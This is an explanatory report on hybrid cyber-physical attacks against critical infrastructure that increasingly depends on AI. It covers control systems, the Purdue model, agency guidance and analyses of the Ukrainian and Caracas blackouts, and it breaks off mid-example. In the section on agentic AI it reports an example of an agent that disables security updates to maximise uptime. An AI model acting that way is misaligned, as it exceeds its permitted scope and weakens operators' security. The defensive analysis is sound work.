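# Hybrid cyber-physical attacks on AI-dependent critical infrastructure

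## How critical infrastructure is controlled, and where AI enters

Critical infrastructure means systems whose loss would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals. A hybrid cyber-physical attack combines digital and physical action against one such target, planned so that each part supports the other. Computers run much of the machinery in these systems, and operators are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to monitor the machinery and give advice, but in some places to control it. A service that relies on AI can fail in ways its engineers never had to consider before, and those failures are hard to understand without knowing how the machinery normally runs.

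Operational technology (OT) is the engineering term for the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, also includes the systems that run a building's heating and ventilation, and the electronic locks on its doors. A hospital therefore contains a lot of OT, even though it doesn't manufacture anything.

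### One tank, one loop

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. Take an invented town, Hillmere, which draws its water from a single tank six metres deep. The operators want the water to stand at four metres. A sensor measures the level and sends the number to a controller, a small computer beside the tank. The controller holds the target, which engineers call the set point, and a rule for turning the gap between target and measurement into a command. The command goes to an actuator, the part that moves something; here it is the motor on the inlet valve. A simple rule would be:

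valve opening (%) = 50 + 40 × (4.0 − measured level in metres)

At four metres the valve is half open, which on a normal afternoon lets in as much water as the town uses. When everyone showers in the morning, the level drops to 3.5 metres and the rule opens the valve to 70%. As demand eases and the tank refills, the valve closes back towards 50%. If the level overshoots to 4.5 metres, the rule reduces the opening to 30%. NIST calls this a closed loop because the output (water in the tank) feeds back into the input (the next measurement). An open loop would move the valve by fixed settings, such as a timetable, regardless of the level. In manual mode, a person controls the valve entirely. Loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, and they often nest. For example, a slower loop that controls pressure across the town might raise or lower the tank's set point.

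The formula uses the measured water level, not the true level. If the sensor sticks at 3.5 metres, the valve stays 70% open however full the tank is. On a night when demand is low, the tank then overflows, even though the controller and the valve are both working as designed.

Some control loops do not close automatically. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Humayed, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes a chemical tank whose controller can respond to a high temperature by alerting the control centre or by switching on the cooling. The paper also classifies the parts of such a system by their contact with the physical world. The tank and its cooling fans are physical, messages between the controller and the control centre are cyber, and the sensor, controller and actuator are cyber-physical because they interact with both sides. The same equipment can change category with its task. A utility's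 control centre does purely cyber work when it stores readings from household meters, and cyber-physical work when it sends a command that cuts off a house.

### From the controller to the control room

The computer at Hillmere's tank is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged device that runs a program engineers wrote for it. A PLC can run a small process alone, but larger operations add a supervisory layer. For equipment spread over a wide area, such as pipelines, power lines and water mains, that layer is a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. A central server collects readings from each remote site at set intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples, and sends out new set points when operators want them. A single-site operation, such as a refinery or a treatment works, more often has a distributed control system, which coordinates many local controllers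 in one production process.

Operators in the control room see all this through screens called human-machine interfaces, and a database called a historian stores past readings. If Hillmere's radio link fails, the operators can no longer monitor the tank or change its set point, but the PLC at the tank keeps applying its formula. The same loss could be far worse on a power grid. NIST describes a scenario in which a failed communications network leaves grid operators without monitoring or control, a large generating unit goes offline as a result, and the imbalance leads to blackouts that also stop refineries and water treatment.

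OT commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and sometimes for more than 20, while office computers last three to five. OT owners must also plan any outage days or weeks ahead. So AI is usually added to machinery that predates it, rather than built into a plant designed around it.

### The separate safety system

Hillmere's tank has a second level sensor, a simple switch near the rim that shuts a second valve if water reaches it. The switch and valve do not use set points and have no other function. Industrial plants call the full-scale version a safety instrumented system, which consists of sensors, logic and shut-off equipment that bring the process to a safe state once a reading crosses a fixed limit. Engineers call this protection functional safety. Clark, in *Safety all the way through*, quotes a nearly identical example from the International Electrotechnical Commission, in which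 a level switch in a tank of flammable liquid closes the inlet valve before the tank overflows.

The safety system is valuable because it is independent of the ordinary controls. If the two share nothing, a fault in the controls cannot disable the safety system. Designers traditionally kept them physically and logically separate, with no network connection between them. NIST notes that some modern products combine them, which lets the safety system pass information to the control system. This helps operators but gives up some of the separation.

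A fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in the UK on 11 December 2005 showed how much can depend on this last layer. According to *How functional safety helps to save lives* (Erdmann, 2008), an overfill switch failed while workers were pumping fuel into a tank. The fuel spilled over, vaporised, ignited and exploded. Twenty tanks collapsed and the fire burned for four days. Nobody died, but the blast damaged homes and residents had to leave. No attacker was involved. A safety switch is idle almost all the time, so its failure can go unnoticed until the tank overfills.

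### The Purdue levels, and the AI at each

Most engineers use the Purdue model to describe where a given computer sits in these systems. A team led by Theodore Williams at Purdue University published it in 1992, according to the International Society of Automation (ISA). The SANS Institute, in *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, says the model was meant to set good practice for how industrial control systems relate to business networks. It has six levels, numbered from 0 at the machinery to 5 in the corporate offices. The levels also serve as a security plan. NIST advises firewall rules that let each level communicate only with the levels next to it, so that an office computer at level 4 has no direct path to a controller at level 1.

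In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States and six allied countries used the same levels to map AI in their joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| Level | What sits there | AI uses listed by CISA and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplies the data for training models and spotting deviations |
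| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models inside the controller, for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping to a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, historians | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
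| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together, for instance to detect threats |

In the agencies' table, models that predict numbers tend to appear at the lower levels, near the machinery, and models that handle language at the higher levels, in the offices, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The table is a good guide to where AI can be used, but it lists established and potential uses together and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how much AI any real plant has.

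The Purdue hierarchy is also tidier than the equipment now on sale. CISA and its partners report that some OT devices come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Such a device, installed at level 1, would connect directly to its vendor, bypassing every level in between. The agencies prefer that plants push data out to the AI, with no standing connection back in. ISA acknowledges that people have questioned the hierarchy in recent years, but defends it as essential to control system design. The levels are still the clearest way to say where something is, but a diagram of them does not prove that anything keeps them separate.

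### Four kinds of AI

US law defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. CISA and its partners adopt that definition and count ordinary PLC routines among the kinds of AI that involve no machine learning. By that standard, Hillmere's one-line formula is AI. The agencies aim their advice at systems that learned their behaviour from data, and this narrower sense is the one that matters for the failures described later. An engineer can read Hillmere's formula and work out what the valve will do at any level, but nobody can work out what a trained model will do by reading it that way.

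A predictive model turns measurements into a number or a label, such as the chance that a pump will fail this month. The agencies give a hypothetical example of a model that warns of generator failures 30 days ahead, with a target of 25% less downtime. The risk they list is that staff replace a part too early. That harm stays modest because a person reads the output before anything is done to the equipment.

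A learned controller sends its output to the machinery. It might set Hillmere's valve directly, or adjust the set point every few minutes to save on pumping costs. Its mathematics can be identical to a predictive model's, so where the output goes is a better guide to the system's role than the product label. CISA and its partners make this distinction between "passive" AI, whose advice people can feed into their normal procedures, and "active" AI, which influences control directly, so that trouble can escalate before operators notice it. They want plants to limit active control without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because some models run too slowly for the process. A model can also lose accuracy when the plant changes in ways its training data never covered, and a learned controller keeps adjusting the machinery while that happens.

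Large language models take a request in ordinary language and compose a reply. Their makers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. This suits office work better than a control system that must respond identically every time. The models can also produce plausible but false statements. The agencies conclude that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT. Better models will make fewer false statements, but they will not by themselves solve another problem the agencies raise, which is that auditors struggle to establish why a model gave a particular answer. The agencies treat it as an open question whether tools for explaining models are good enough for OT.

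An AI agent is a model that can take actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, describes a typical agent as a language model connected to software tools, outside data, a memory and a way of planning. The agent pursues a goal such as "minimise downtime for this server" without continuous human intervention, and it may do so in ways its operators did not intend. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's running time might switch off security updates because they force restarts. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. But they also observe that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities", so some operators have already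 gone further than the advice allows.

CISA and its partners warn that staff can come to rely too heavily on any type of AI, and they ask for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable physical harm, whether the cause is corrosion, a tired operator or an intruder. Security is protection against deliberate interference. CISA and its partners define both more narrowly in their guidance, where safety always means functional safety and security means the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. That definition of security suits a document about computers but is too narrow for hybrid attacks, because someone who cuts through a fence has interfered deliberately without touching any information.

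Safety and security usually align in operational technology (OT), but when they conflict, safety comes first. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Office security programmes typically put the confidentiality of information first, whereas OT puts it last.

An office computer locks its screen after a few idle minutes. On an operator's screen, this is dangerous because entering a password during an emergency takes time the operator may not have. NIST accepts that a site may relax the screen lock where an emergency demands an immediate response, and suggests putting the display in an area with controlled physical access instead. Hillmere therefore leaves its control-room screens unlocked and has an electronic lock on the door.

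Safety and security rules can conflict over a door lock. For security, the door must stay locked unless someone presents authorisation. For safety, it must unlock when there is a fire. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) shows with a small example how to catch this kind of conflict early. Engineers write both rules as logic, and a program looks for any situation in which the door would have to be locked and unlocked at once. With two yes-or-no facts, authorisation and fire, there are four situations, and the rules conflict in the one where there is a fire and nobody presents authorisation. One possible fix is to have the lock check for a fire signal before requiring authorisation.

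That repair is right because people must be able to get out. But it makes the door only as secure as the fire alarm, and the screens behind the door have no lock of their own.

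## What counts as a hybrid cyber-physical attack

Suppose someone sets off the fire alarm at Hillmere's waterworks. The control-room door unlocks and the staff leave. The intruder walks in, finds a screen with no lock, and raises the tank's set point from four metres to five. This is a hybrid cyber-physical attack because it meets three conditions:

1. Digital action: the attacker interferes with computers, networks or data, or uses them to spy. At Hillmere this is the new set point.
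2. Physical action: the attacker or an accomplice does something by physical means to equipment, buildings or people. At Hillmere this is the false alarm and the walk through the door.
3. A link: somebody plans one action to support the other, by making it possible, easier, more harmful or harder to notice. Without the alarm, the intruder would not have reached the screen.

One person can do both parts, or two people can share them, and months may pass in between. Only what the attackers do counts towards the second condition. A digital attack launched from another country can burst a pipe, but the burst is an effect of the attack, so it doesn't count. Much of the confusion over the word "cyber-physical" comes from mixing up physical actions and physical effects.

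### Attacks that look similar

| Term | What the attackers do | Example at Hillmere |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-physical attack | Digital action only, with a physical effect | Someone changes the set point from far away and the water rises |
| Physical-to-cyber attack | Physical action only, with a digital effect | Someone wedges the level sensor at 3.5 metres, so the controller holds the valve at 70% |
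| Unrelated simultaneous attacks | Digital and physical actions with no common plan | Thieves steal copper cable on the night that a criminal gang locks the billing computers |
| Cyber-enabled physical attack (hybrid) | Digital action that makes a physical attack easier | Someone silences the door alarm over the network while an accomplice breaks in and damages a pump |
| Physical-enabled cyber attack (hybrid) | Physical action that makes a digital attack possible | The false fire alarm opens the way to the screens |

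In *Partially Observable Games for Secure Autonomy*, a study of drones, robots and spacecraft, Ahmadi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2020) distinguished the attack types in the table's first two rows. They call the second type a "physical-cyber" attack and give the example of interfering with a motion sensor so that the vehicle's computer makes a wrong decision. The wedged sensor at Hillmere works the same way. Ahmadi and colleagues consider both types harder to diagnose than ordinary attacks because the cause is on one side of the system, physical or cyber, and the symptom is on the other.

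Unrelated attacks can do as much harm as coordinated ones. If the cable theft stops a pump and Hillmere's staff can't look up customers' addresses on the locked computers, they face the same problems whether or not the thieves and the gang worked together. Coordination matters afterwards, when investigators want to know who did it and whether the same people could do it again.

Hybrid warfare is a much wider term, usually meaning one state's campaign against another that mixes military force with sabotage, propaganda, economic pressure and cyber attacks. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a series of events that could fit. In December 2025 the US military seized a tanker belonging to Venezuela's state oil company. A week later a cyber attack took down the company's website and reportedly held up its oil deliveries, and in January 2026 US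 forces captured the country's president. The company blamed the US government for the cyber attack, though independent researchers have not confirmed this. Even if one government ordered all three actions for a single political aim, that by itself would not make them a hybrid attack on a single target, and nobody has shown that seizing the tanker helped anyone attack the website.

### The vocabulary of nuclear security

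The names in the table's last two rows are common among people who protect nuclear sites. *Identifying and Defeating Blended Cyber-Physical Security Threats* defined both in 2007 and called the whole family "blended" attacks. Wyss, Sholander and colleagues wrote the paper at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Their example is a twelve-foot wall with a computer-controlled gate. If a large accomplice boosts an intruder over the wall, the attack is purely physical. If an accomplice instead opens the gate over the network, it is a cyber-enabled physical attack.

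Wyss and colleagues set a stricter condition than the third one above. In their account, a blended attack fails unless both stages succeed. A digital action that only slows repairs after a bombing would not qualify, since the bombing succeeds without it. This rule suits a guarded site, where the question is whether an intruder reaches a particular room. It suits a power grid less well, because harm to a grid comes in degrees and an attacker can gain a lot by prolonging an outage.

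*Cyber / Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* (MacDonald and Simpkins, 2012) lists the same two types alongside purely physical and purely digital attacks. It also describes attackers who begin in one domain to weaken something in the other, withdraw, and then exploit the weakness to go further in. Such an attack could be cyber-enabled at one step and physical-enabled at another, so the two names describe individual steps better than the whole attack.

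In more recent work, Sandia National Laboratories often uses "cyber-physical" for what Wyss and colleagues called "blended". Its *Cyber Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities* (2026) describes a discussion exercise in which digital and physical adversaries threaten an imaginary reactor. In its *Cyber Physical Attack* (2026), a digital attack always weakens the site's cameras, locks or perimeter sensors before the physical attack begins. Another Sandia study, *Defensive Cybersecurity Architecture Design Using Force-on-Force Cyber-Physical Modeling*, uses the older term "cyber-enabled physical intrusions" and describes defence against them as "poorly understood".

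Power engineers use "cyber-physical" in yet another way. *GRID-MRI* (2026) models what it calls coordinated cyber-physical attacks on a simulated grid with nine solar plants. In its three scenarios, an attacker gives one plant false instructions, cuts communications with six, or disconnects all nine in sequence. The paper bases the attacker on the digital attack against Polish energy infrastructure in December 2025, and nobody physically touches the equipment in any scenario. "Coordinated" here means that several digital actions follow one plan.

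*AdaptoNet* (2026), which presents a system for detecting attacks on grids, comes closer to the hybrid definition. Its attacker causes a power line to fail and corrupts or blocks measurements from part of the grid so that operators have trouble seeing the failure. The paper calls the line failure "physical disruption" but allows the attacker to cause it remotely. The attack is hybrid if somebody cuts the line on site, but only cyber-physical if somebody switches it off over a network, because both actions are then digital, even though the effect on the grid and its operators is the same.

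So the label in a study or news story does little to establish whether an attack counts as hybrid. Three real incidents show why this is hard to decide, and each has a different gap.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They remotely opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines, at dozens of substations. Staff at six Ukrainian organisations told a US government team that the attacks came within 30 minutes of one another, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours, but had to run their networks under constraints for some time afterwards.

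At one or more of the companies, the attackers also flooded the call centre with thousands of calls, so that customers could not report outages. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute and the North American electricity industry's security information centre (E-ISAC), sorts the attackers' actions by role. Opening the breakers was the primary attack. The calls and the interference with the companies' own backup power were "supporting" attacks. Erasing computers and disabling equipment at substations were "amplifying" attacks, which delayed the repair.

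The purpose of the calls is less certain than their existence. eWeek's *Attacks on Ukrainian Power Providers Hold Lessons for the Future* quotes Robert Lee of SANS, who said that a grid operator learns of an outage either from the control system or from customers who ring up. By this explanation, the attackers would have blocked customers' calls to keep the operators unaware of the outage. E-ISAC and SANS, in a report Lee co-wrote, started from the same idea but came to think it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate customers. Either purpose supports the blackout, but only the first would make it harder for operators to notice.

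This incident was a cyber-physical attack in several well-coordinated parts. It meets the first and third conditions but fails the second because it involved no physical action. No published account puts an attacker at a substation or a call centre. The phone calls were not a physical element, even though they arrived outside the control system and people had to answer them, because the attackers made them remotely through a communications network.

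The attacks were almost certainly coordinated. The three companies ran different control systems, and the attackers had learned to operate each one. E-ISAC and SANS estimate that the attackers had been inside the networks for more than six months. The attackers then struck all three companies within half an hour. Investigators could infer a plan from the preparation and timing, without an intercepted order. However, the US team could not independently review technical evidence, and CISA does not mention the phone calls in its account. E-ISAC and SANS describe the calls from public reports and their own analysis.

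### Ukraine, October 2022

On 10 October 2022, Russia began several days of missile strikes on critical infrastructure in cities across Ukraine. The same day, hackers caused a power outage at a Ukrainian organisation in one of those cities. The security firm Mandiant investigated, and its report, *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023), attributed the outage to Sandworm, a hacking group that US indictments tie to Russian military intelligence.

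Mandiant established a good deal about Sandworm's preparation:

- The group was inside the organisation's network by June 2022, and may have had access to the system that supervised its substations for up to three months.
- A file dated 23 September suggests that the means of causing the outage may have existed 17 days before anyone used it. The investigators suggest that the hackers may have been waiting for a particular moment.
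- The outage came on the opening day of the missile campaign, and the campaign included the city where the victim was.

Mandiant, though, wrote that "we lack sufficient evidence to assess a possible link" between the hackers and the missiles. Its investigators could not recover the commands that the hackers sent, so even their account of what happened at the breakers is only a "likely" one. They also could not measure the damage the hackers caused, because the strikes had led Ukraine to make emergency shutdowns lasting several hours. Nathan Brubaker, who led Mandiant's work on emerging threats, said in The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) that Mandiant was "not able to disentangle" the hackers' outage from everything else.

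Two days after the outage, Sandworm erased data on the victim's office computers but not on the supervisory system. Mandiant found this odd because the hackers had otherwise tried to remove their traces from the supervisory system, and erasing it would have helped. Mandiant suggests that one explanation is poor coordination between the people or teams involved. This is little evidence about whether the hackers were in contact with the missile forces, but it is a reason not to assume that everything a military does in the same week is part of one careful plan.

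Some later accounts are much more confident, such as RUSI's 2026 commentary, which presents Sandworm's coordination with the missile strikes as fact. Ukrainian officials had also warned of such coordination before Mandiant published, but according to The Record they never gave details of how it worked or which facilities it affected. RUSI may well be right, since the hackers and the missile crews served the same state in the same war, but the evidence Mandiant published doesn't establish that they coordinated.

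The third condition can be met even if only one side coordinates. Sandworm's officers could have learned the date of the strikes and timed their outage to match without the missile forces knowing. That would still be a hybrid attack if they meant the outage to make the strikes more harmful or the repairs slower, but not if they chose the date only because their superiors wanted visible results that week.

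### Caracas, January 2026

US forces raided Caracas on 3 January 2026 and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Parts of the city lost power. Donald Trump said that "the lights of Caracas were largely turned off due to a certain expertise", and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "layering different effects" from Cyber Command and Space Command. According to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, unnamed officials then told The New York Times that US hackers had switched off the power and could restore it within minutes. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) described the attack on the grid as entirely digital, with no bombed towers or severed lines.

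However, substations were visibly damaged. Airwars (2026), a non-profit group that records civilian harm in wars, reproduced a 4 January statement in which the Venezuelan state power company reported severe damage to two substations and several lines out of service, and listed the districts still without power. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes published images of at least three damaged substations, with bullet holes, leaking oil and, at one, fires still burning. Electricity and military specialists who looked at the material told CyberScoop that this damage could explain the outages without a cyberattack.

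Specialists looking at almost the same facts have disagreed about whether hacking or physical damage caused the blackout during the Maduro raid. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reports that power returned at several substations within two hours. Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer, took this as a sign of hacking, because bombed equipment doesn't come back that quickly. A Venezuelan systems engineer told CyberScoop that the affected areas were dark for a couple of hours, and experts in the same report took this as a sign of physical damage, because power lost to a purely digital attack should return within minutes. The New York Times reported that some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was captured had no power for up to 36 hours. A two-hour outage on a weak grid does little to show which explanation is right. The 36-hour outages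 fit physical damage better, though different districts may have lost power for different reasons.

Axios also lists clues that do not depend on how long the outage lasted. The lights went out only in certain areas where the operation took place, and they went out at once, without the flicker of an ordinary failure. Both suggest a deliberate act, but gunfire can also be deliberate and local, as can some other proposed methods, such as graphite bombs, which short-circuit electrical equipment, or accomplices switching off the power by hand.

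Mark Montgomery, a retired US rear admiral, suggested to CyberScoop that the blackout in Venezuela may have involved a digital attack on the power supply followed by missile strikes. Earl Shockley, a former grid engineer, described how physical damage could then stop the Venezuelans from restoring power quickly. If events went that way, the blackout was a clear hybrid attack, in which a digital attack cut the power and physical damage prolonged the outage. But both men were reasoning from what would make military sense, and neither offered evidence that it happened.

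In later statements, officials gave more detail about planning and less about the power outage. In January a senior officer, Brigadier General Ryan Messer, told senators about a new cell that exists to "integrate, coordinate and synchronize" cyber operations and other non-destructive methods with military plans. Defense One's *US military used new 'non-kinetic' cell to guide cyber ops* (2026) reports that the cell contributed to the capture of Maduro. In June the head of Cyber Command told a congressional committee that the command had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission, but he did not mention the grid (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, credited cyber operations with a "flawless intelligence picture" that allowed US forces to find Maduro. *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center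 in capture of Venezuela's Maduro* (Matishak, 2026) calls this the most public acknowledgement so far of the digital side of the operation.

Whether Caracas counts therefore depends on the target. If it was Maduro, the operation meets all three conditions by the officials' account, since digital spying guided a physical raid and the two had a common plan. That makes the raid a cyber-enabled physical attack, though not one on critical infrastructure. If the target was the power grid, the physical action is well documented and Messer's testimony makes joint planning likely, but the digital action remains unproven because nobody has published technical evidence that hackers switched anything off.

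The raid also shows that the border between digital and physical is unsettled. US aircraft may have jammed Venezuelan radar by flooding it with radio energy. RUSI groups jamming with bombs as "kinetic", while Defense One groups electronic warfare with cyber operations as "non-kinetic". Ahmadi and colleagues place physical communication channels on the physical side of a system, which makes jamming a radio link a physical action. This rule is sensible because a jammer sends energy and does not need to alter any data or program. However, the choice of rule changes how many attacks count as hybrid.

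### Telling coordination from coincidence

People who suspect coordination usually point to timing first. How much a match in timing proves depends on how easily it could have happened by chance, and a short calculation with invented numbers shows how much this varies. At Hillmere, someone cuts through the fence of a pumping station. On the same day, an intruder who has been in the station's network for a month shuts down its pumps. Investigators can compare the two explanations with a standard rule of probability:

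odds of coordination afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of this timing if coordinated ÷ chance of this timing if unrelated)

Suppose the investigators start by giving coordination one chance in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. If the two events are unrelated, the network intruder could have acted on any of 30 days, so the chance of hitting the day of the fence-cutting is 1 in 30. If they are coordinated, assume the planner would certainly have chosen the same day. The timing then multiplies the odds by 30, giving 30 to 99, or a probability of about 23%.

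If vandals cut the fence on ten days out of every 30, an unrelated intruder would match one of those days a third of the time. The timing then multiplies the odds of coordination by only three, so the probability of coordination is about 3%. If the fence was cut only once in the 30 days and reliable clocks put both events in the same hour, the chance that an unrelated intruder would match that hour is 1 in 720. The probability of coordination then rises to about 88%, assuming a planner would have aimed for that hour.

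This is why a match with the opening day of the October 2022 missile campaign is stronger evidence of a link than a match with a later day, when strikes and power cuts had become routine. The starting odds of a link were also far higher than 1 in 100, since both groups served the same military. But the calculation can't distinguish a joint plan from a common cause. Two groups that never communicate may both choose to attack on a national holiday or after the same speech.

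Better evidence of coordination is that one action would have been pointless without the other. If someone silences the alarm on a single door and a burglar comes through that door ten minutes later, coincidence is unlikely. The phone calls in 2015 partly meet this test, because flooding a power company's complaints line achieves little when the power is on. The October 2022 outage does not meet it, because Sandworm could have wanted the outage with or without missile strikes, and had caused outages in Ukraine in years when there were none.

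A tool that sits ready but unused is weaker evidence, because the attacker may be waiting for a signal but may also still be testing the tool or not yet have permission to use it. Orders, messages and testimony are the strongest evidence, but states usually keep them secret. Messer's description of the planning cell is a rare exception, though it covers only how the United States plans operations in general.

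Before anyone can prove a link, they have to prove that both actions took place. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) points out that a physical disturbance can produce digital symptoms that people may mistake for a digital attack. For example, a wrecked substation stops sending measurements, which can look in the control room just like a communications failure caused by hackers. The researchers suggest comparing what the computers reported with what the equipment did. In Caracas, the most useful record would show whether the breakers opened on command before the first shots hit the substations, or only afterwards. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told Axios that the Venezuelan power company might not have the data to establish a digital cause.

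An outage on a grid in poor repair may also be an ordinary failure. Maduro blamed US hackers for a huge blackout in 2019, but according to RUSI most experts traced it to decay and a fire that destroyed transmission lines. The way security work is organised can also make a hybrid attack harder to recognise. Wyss and colleagues observed that separate teams, with very different cultures, analyse physical and digital security and write separate reports. Hillmere's police would know about the cut fence and its network staff would have the logs, but only someone who put the two on one timeline would see the link.

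### The operators' AI

Nobody has shown that the attackers exploited an operator's AI system in any of these three incidents. According to investigators, the attackers caused the two Ukrainian outages through ordinary control systems, which carried out their instructions as they would an operator's. The proposed explanations for Caracas range from hacking to gunfire, and none involves AI at the power company. One expert told Axios that some of the equipment on Venezuela's grid is 50 years old.

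Whether an attacker uses AI is separate from whether the target depends on it, since an attacker that uses AI can black out a grid that doesn't. Ellis said in September 2026 that AI gives the CIA's cyber operations speed and scale that would otherwise be "unimaginable". He did not say whether the agency used it in Caracas.

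## Why a combined attack can do more harm than its parts

Engineers give important equipment several safeguards, on the reasoning that they will hardly ever fail together. The case against relying on this when someone might attack has four steps:

1. Designers treat joint failures as rare because they multiply the separate probabilities.
2. Multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one makes the other no more likely.
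3. An attacker can choose to cause both at once.
4. The calculated rarity therefore gives no protection against an attacker.

Hillmere's tank has two safeguards against overflowing: the ordinary level control, and the separate switch near the rim. Suppose the level control lets the tank fill too high once every ten years, and the switch fails on one in every 100 occasions when it should act. An engineer multiplies:

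1/10 per year × 1/100 = 1/1,000 per year

One overflow in a thousand years is good enough for a town water tank. But the multiplication is a shortcut. The full rule is:

chance of both = chance of the first × chance of the second, given that the first has happened

For the last term, the engineer used the switch's ordinary 1 in 100 chance of failure. If one person raises the set point over the network while an accomplice disables the switch on site, that term is close to 1. How often the tank overflows then depends on how often capable people try. If such a pair turns up once in 50 years and succeeds half the time, Hillmere should expect a deliberate overflow every 100 years, ten times as often as an accidental one. A second, equally reliable switch would cut accidental overflows to one in 100,000 years, but it would not reduce deliberate ones if the accomplice could disable both switches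 on the same visit.

Independence can also fail without an attacker. Le and Kidney list three significant grid disturbances, in 2004, 2007 and 2008, in *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, attributed all three to a single point of failure, a part with no backup. So step 2 is a practical problem even for designers who aren't considering sabotage.

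Step 4 applies only to the calculated figure. The switch still gives Hillmere some protection because it has no network connection. A remote attacker can raise the set point but needs somebody on site to tamper with the switch. Keeping safeguards separate makes an attack harder, but it also gives attackers a reason to combine digital and physical action.

### Alarms, guards and a product

People who protect nuclear sites have a formula for how much one weak part costs the whole:

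effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means the guards reach the intruders in time, and neutralisation means the guards then stop them. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter from a Sandia training course, defines effectiveness as the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability of neutralisation. *Advancing Nuclear Security* (Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as an optional measure for US power reactors, under which a site could change its security plan as long as its effectiveness stayed above a set minimum. A contractor tried the method on a computer model of the Monticello plant in June 2025.

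Guards can't interrupt anyone they don't know about, so the first probability depends on detection, and on early detection. If the guards need four minutes and the barriers past a certain sensor will hold intruders for only three, an alarm from that sensor comes too late to count. For two sensors that do come early enough:

probability of interruption = 1 − (chance the first misses × chance the second misses)

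Suppose Hillmere's waterworks hires guards who win 90% of the confrontations they arrive in time for. A fence sensor detects 70% of intruders, and a door alarm detects 60%.

| Situation | Fence detects | Door detects | Interruption | Effectiveness | Intruders succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 79% | 21% |
| Digital attack weakens the fence sensor | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 58% | 42% |
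| Digital attack weakens both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 17% | 83% |

Weakening the fence sensor does no physical harm on a night when nobody breaks in, and intruders with no digital help fail about four times in five. Combining the two doubles the intruders' chances. The last row shows what happens if both sensors report through the same compromised network, with guards as good as those in the first row. The formula multiplies the two chances of a miss, so it also assumes that the sensors fail independently. A site that calculates 79% this way has assumed that nothing can blind both sensors at once.

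*Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system under a cyber-physical attack* (Tavares, Albuquerque and Giozza, 2022) models an attack on an invented nuclear research site. When a digital attack weakened detection alone, the security system's effectiveness fell from about 90% to 54%, so the intruders' chance of success rose from about 10% to 46%. The guards' response time and their 99% chance of winning a fight with the intruders stayed the same. These figures are for the worst of 36 possible routes from the defenders' point of view, which is the right one to use if the attacker knows the site. The calculation assumes the digital attack has already succeeded, so it shows how much such an attack would help intruders but not how likely they are to carry it out successfully.

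### The grid planner's rule

Grid planners mostly follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the rest of the grid to stay within its safe limits if any single component fails. This saves them from multiplying probabilities for every pair of components. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) makes the criterion law for the EU's transmission grids, and operators there must check their grid against a list of possible losses at least every 15 minutes.

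An invented county around Hillmere draws 135 megawatts (MW) over three identical power lines, 45 MW on each. A line can carry 60 MW indefinitely, or 75 MW for up to 20 minutes before it gets too hot. If one line fails, the other two carry 67.5 MW each. The operators then have 20 minutes to start a local generator and bring the load down to 60 MW a line, so the county keeps its power. If two lines fail, the third has to carry all 135 MW. Its protective equipment disconnects it almost at once, and the county loses power.

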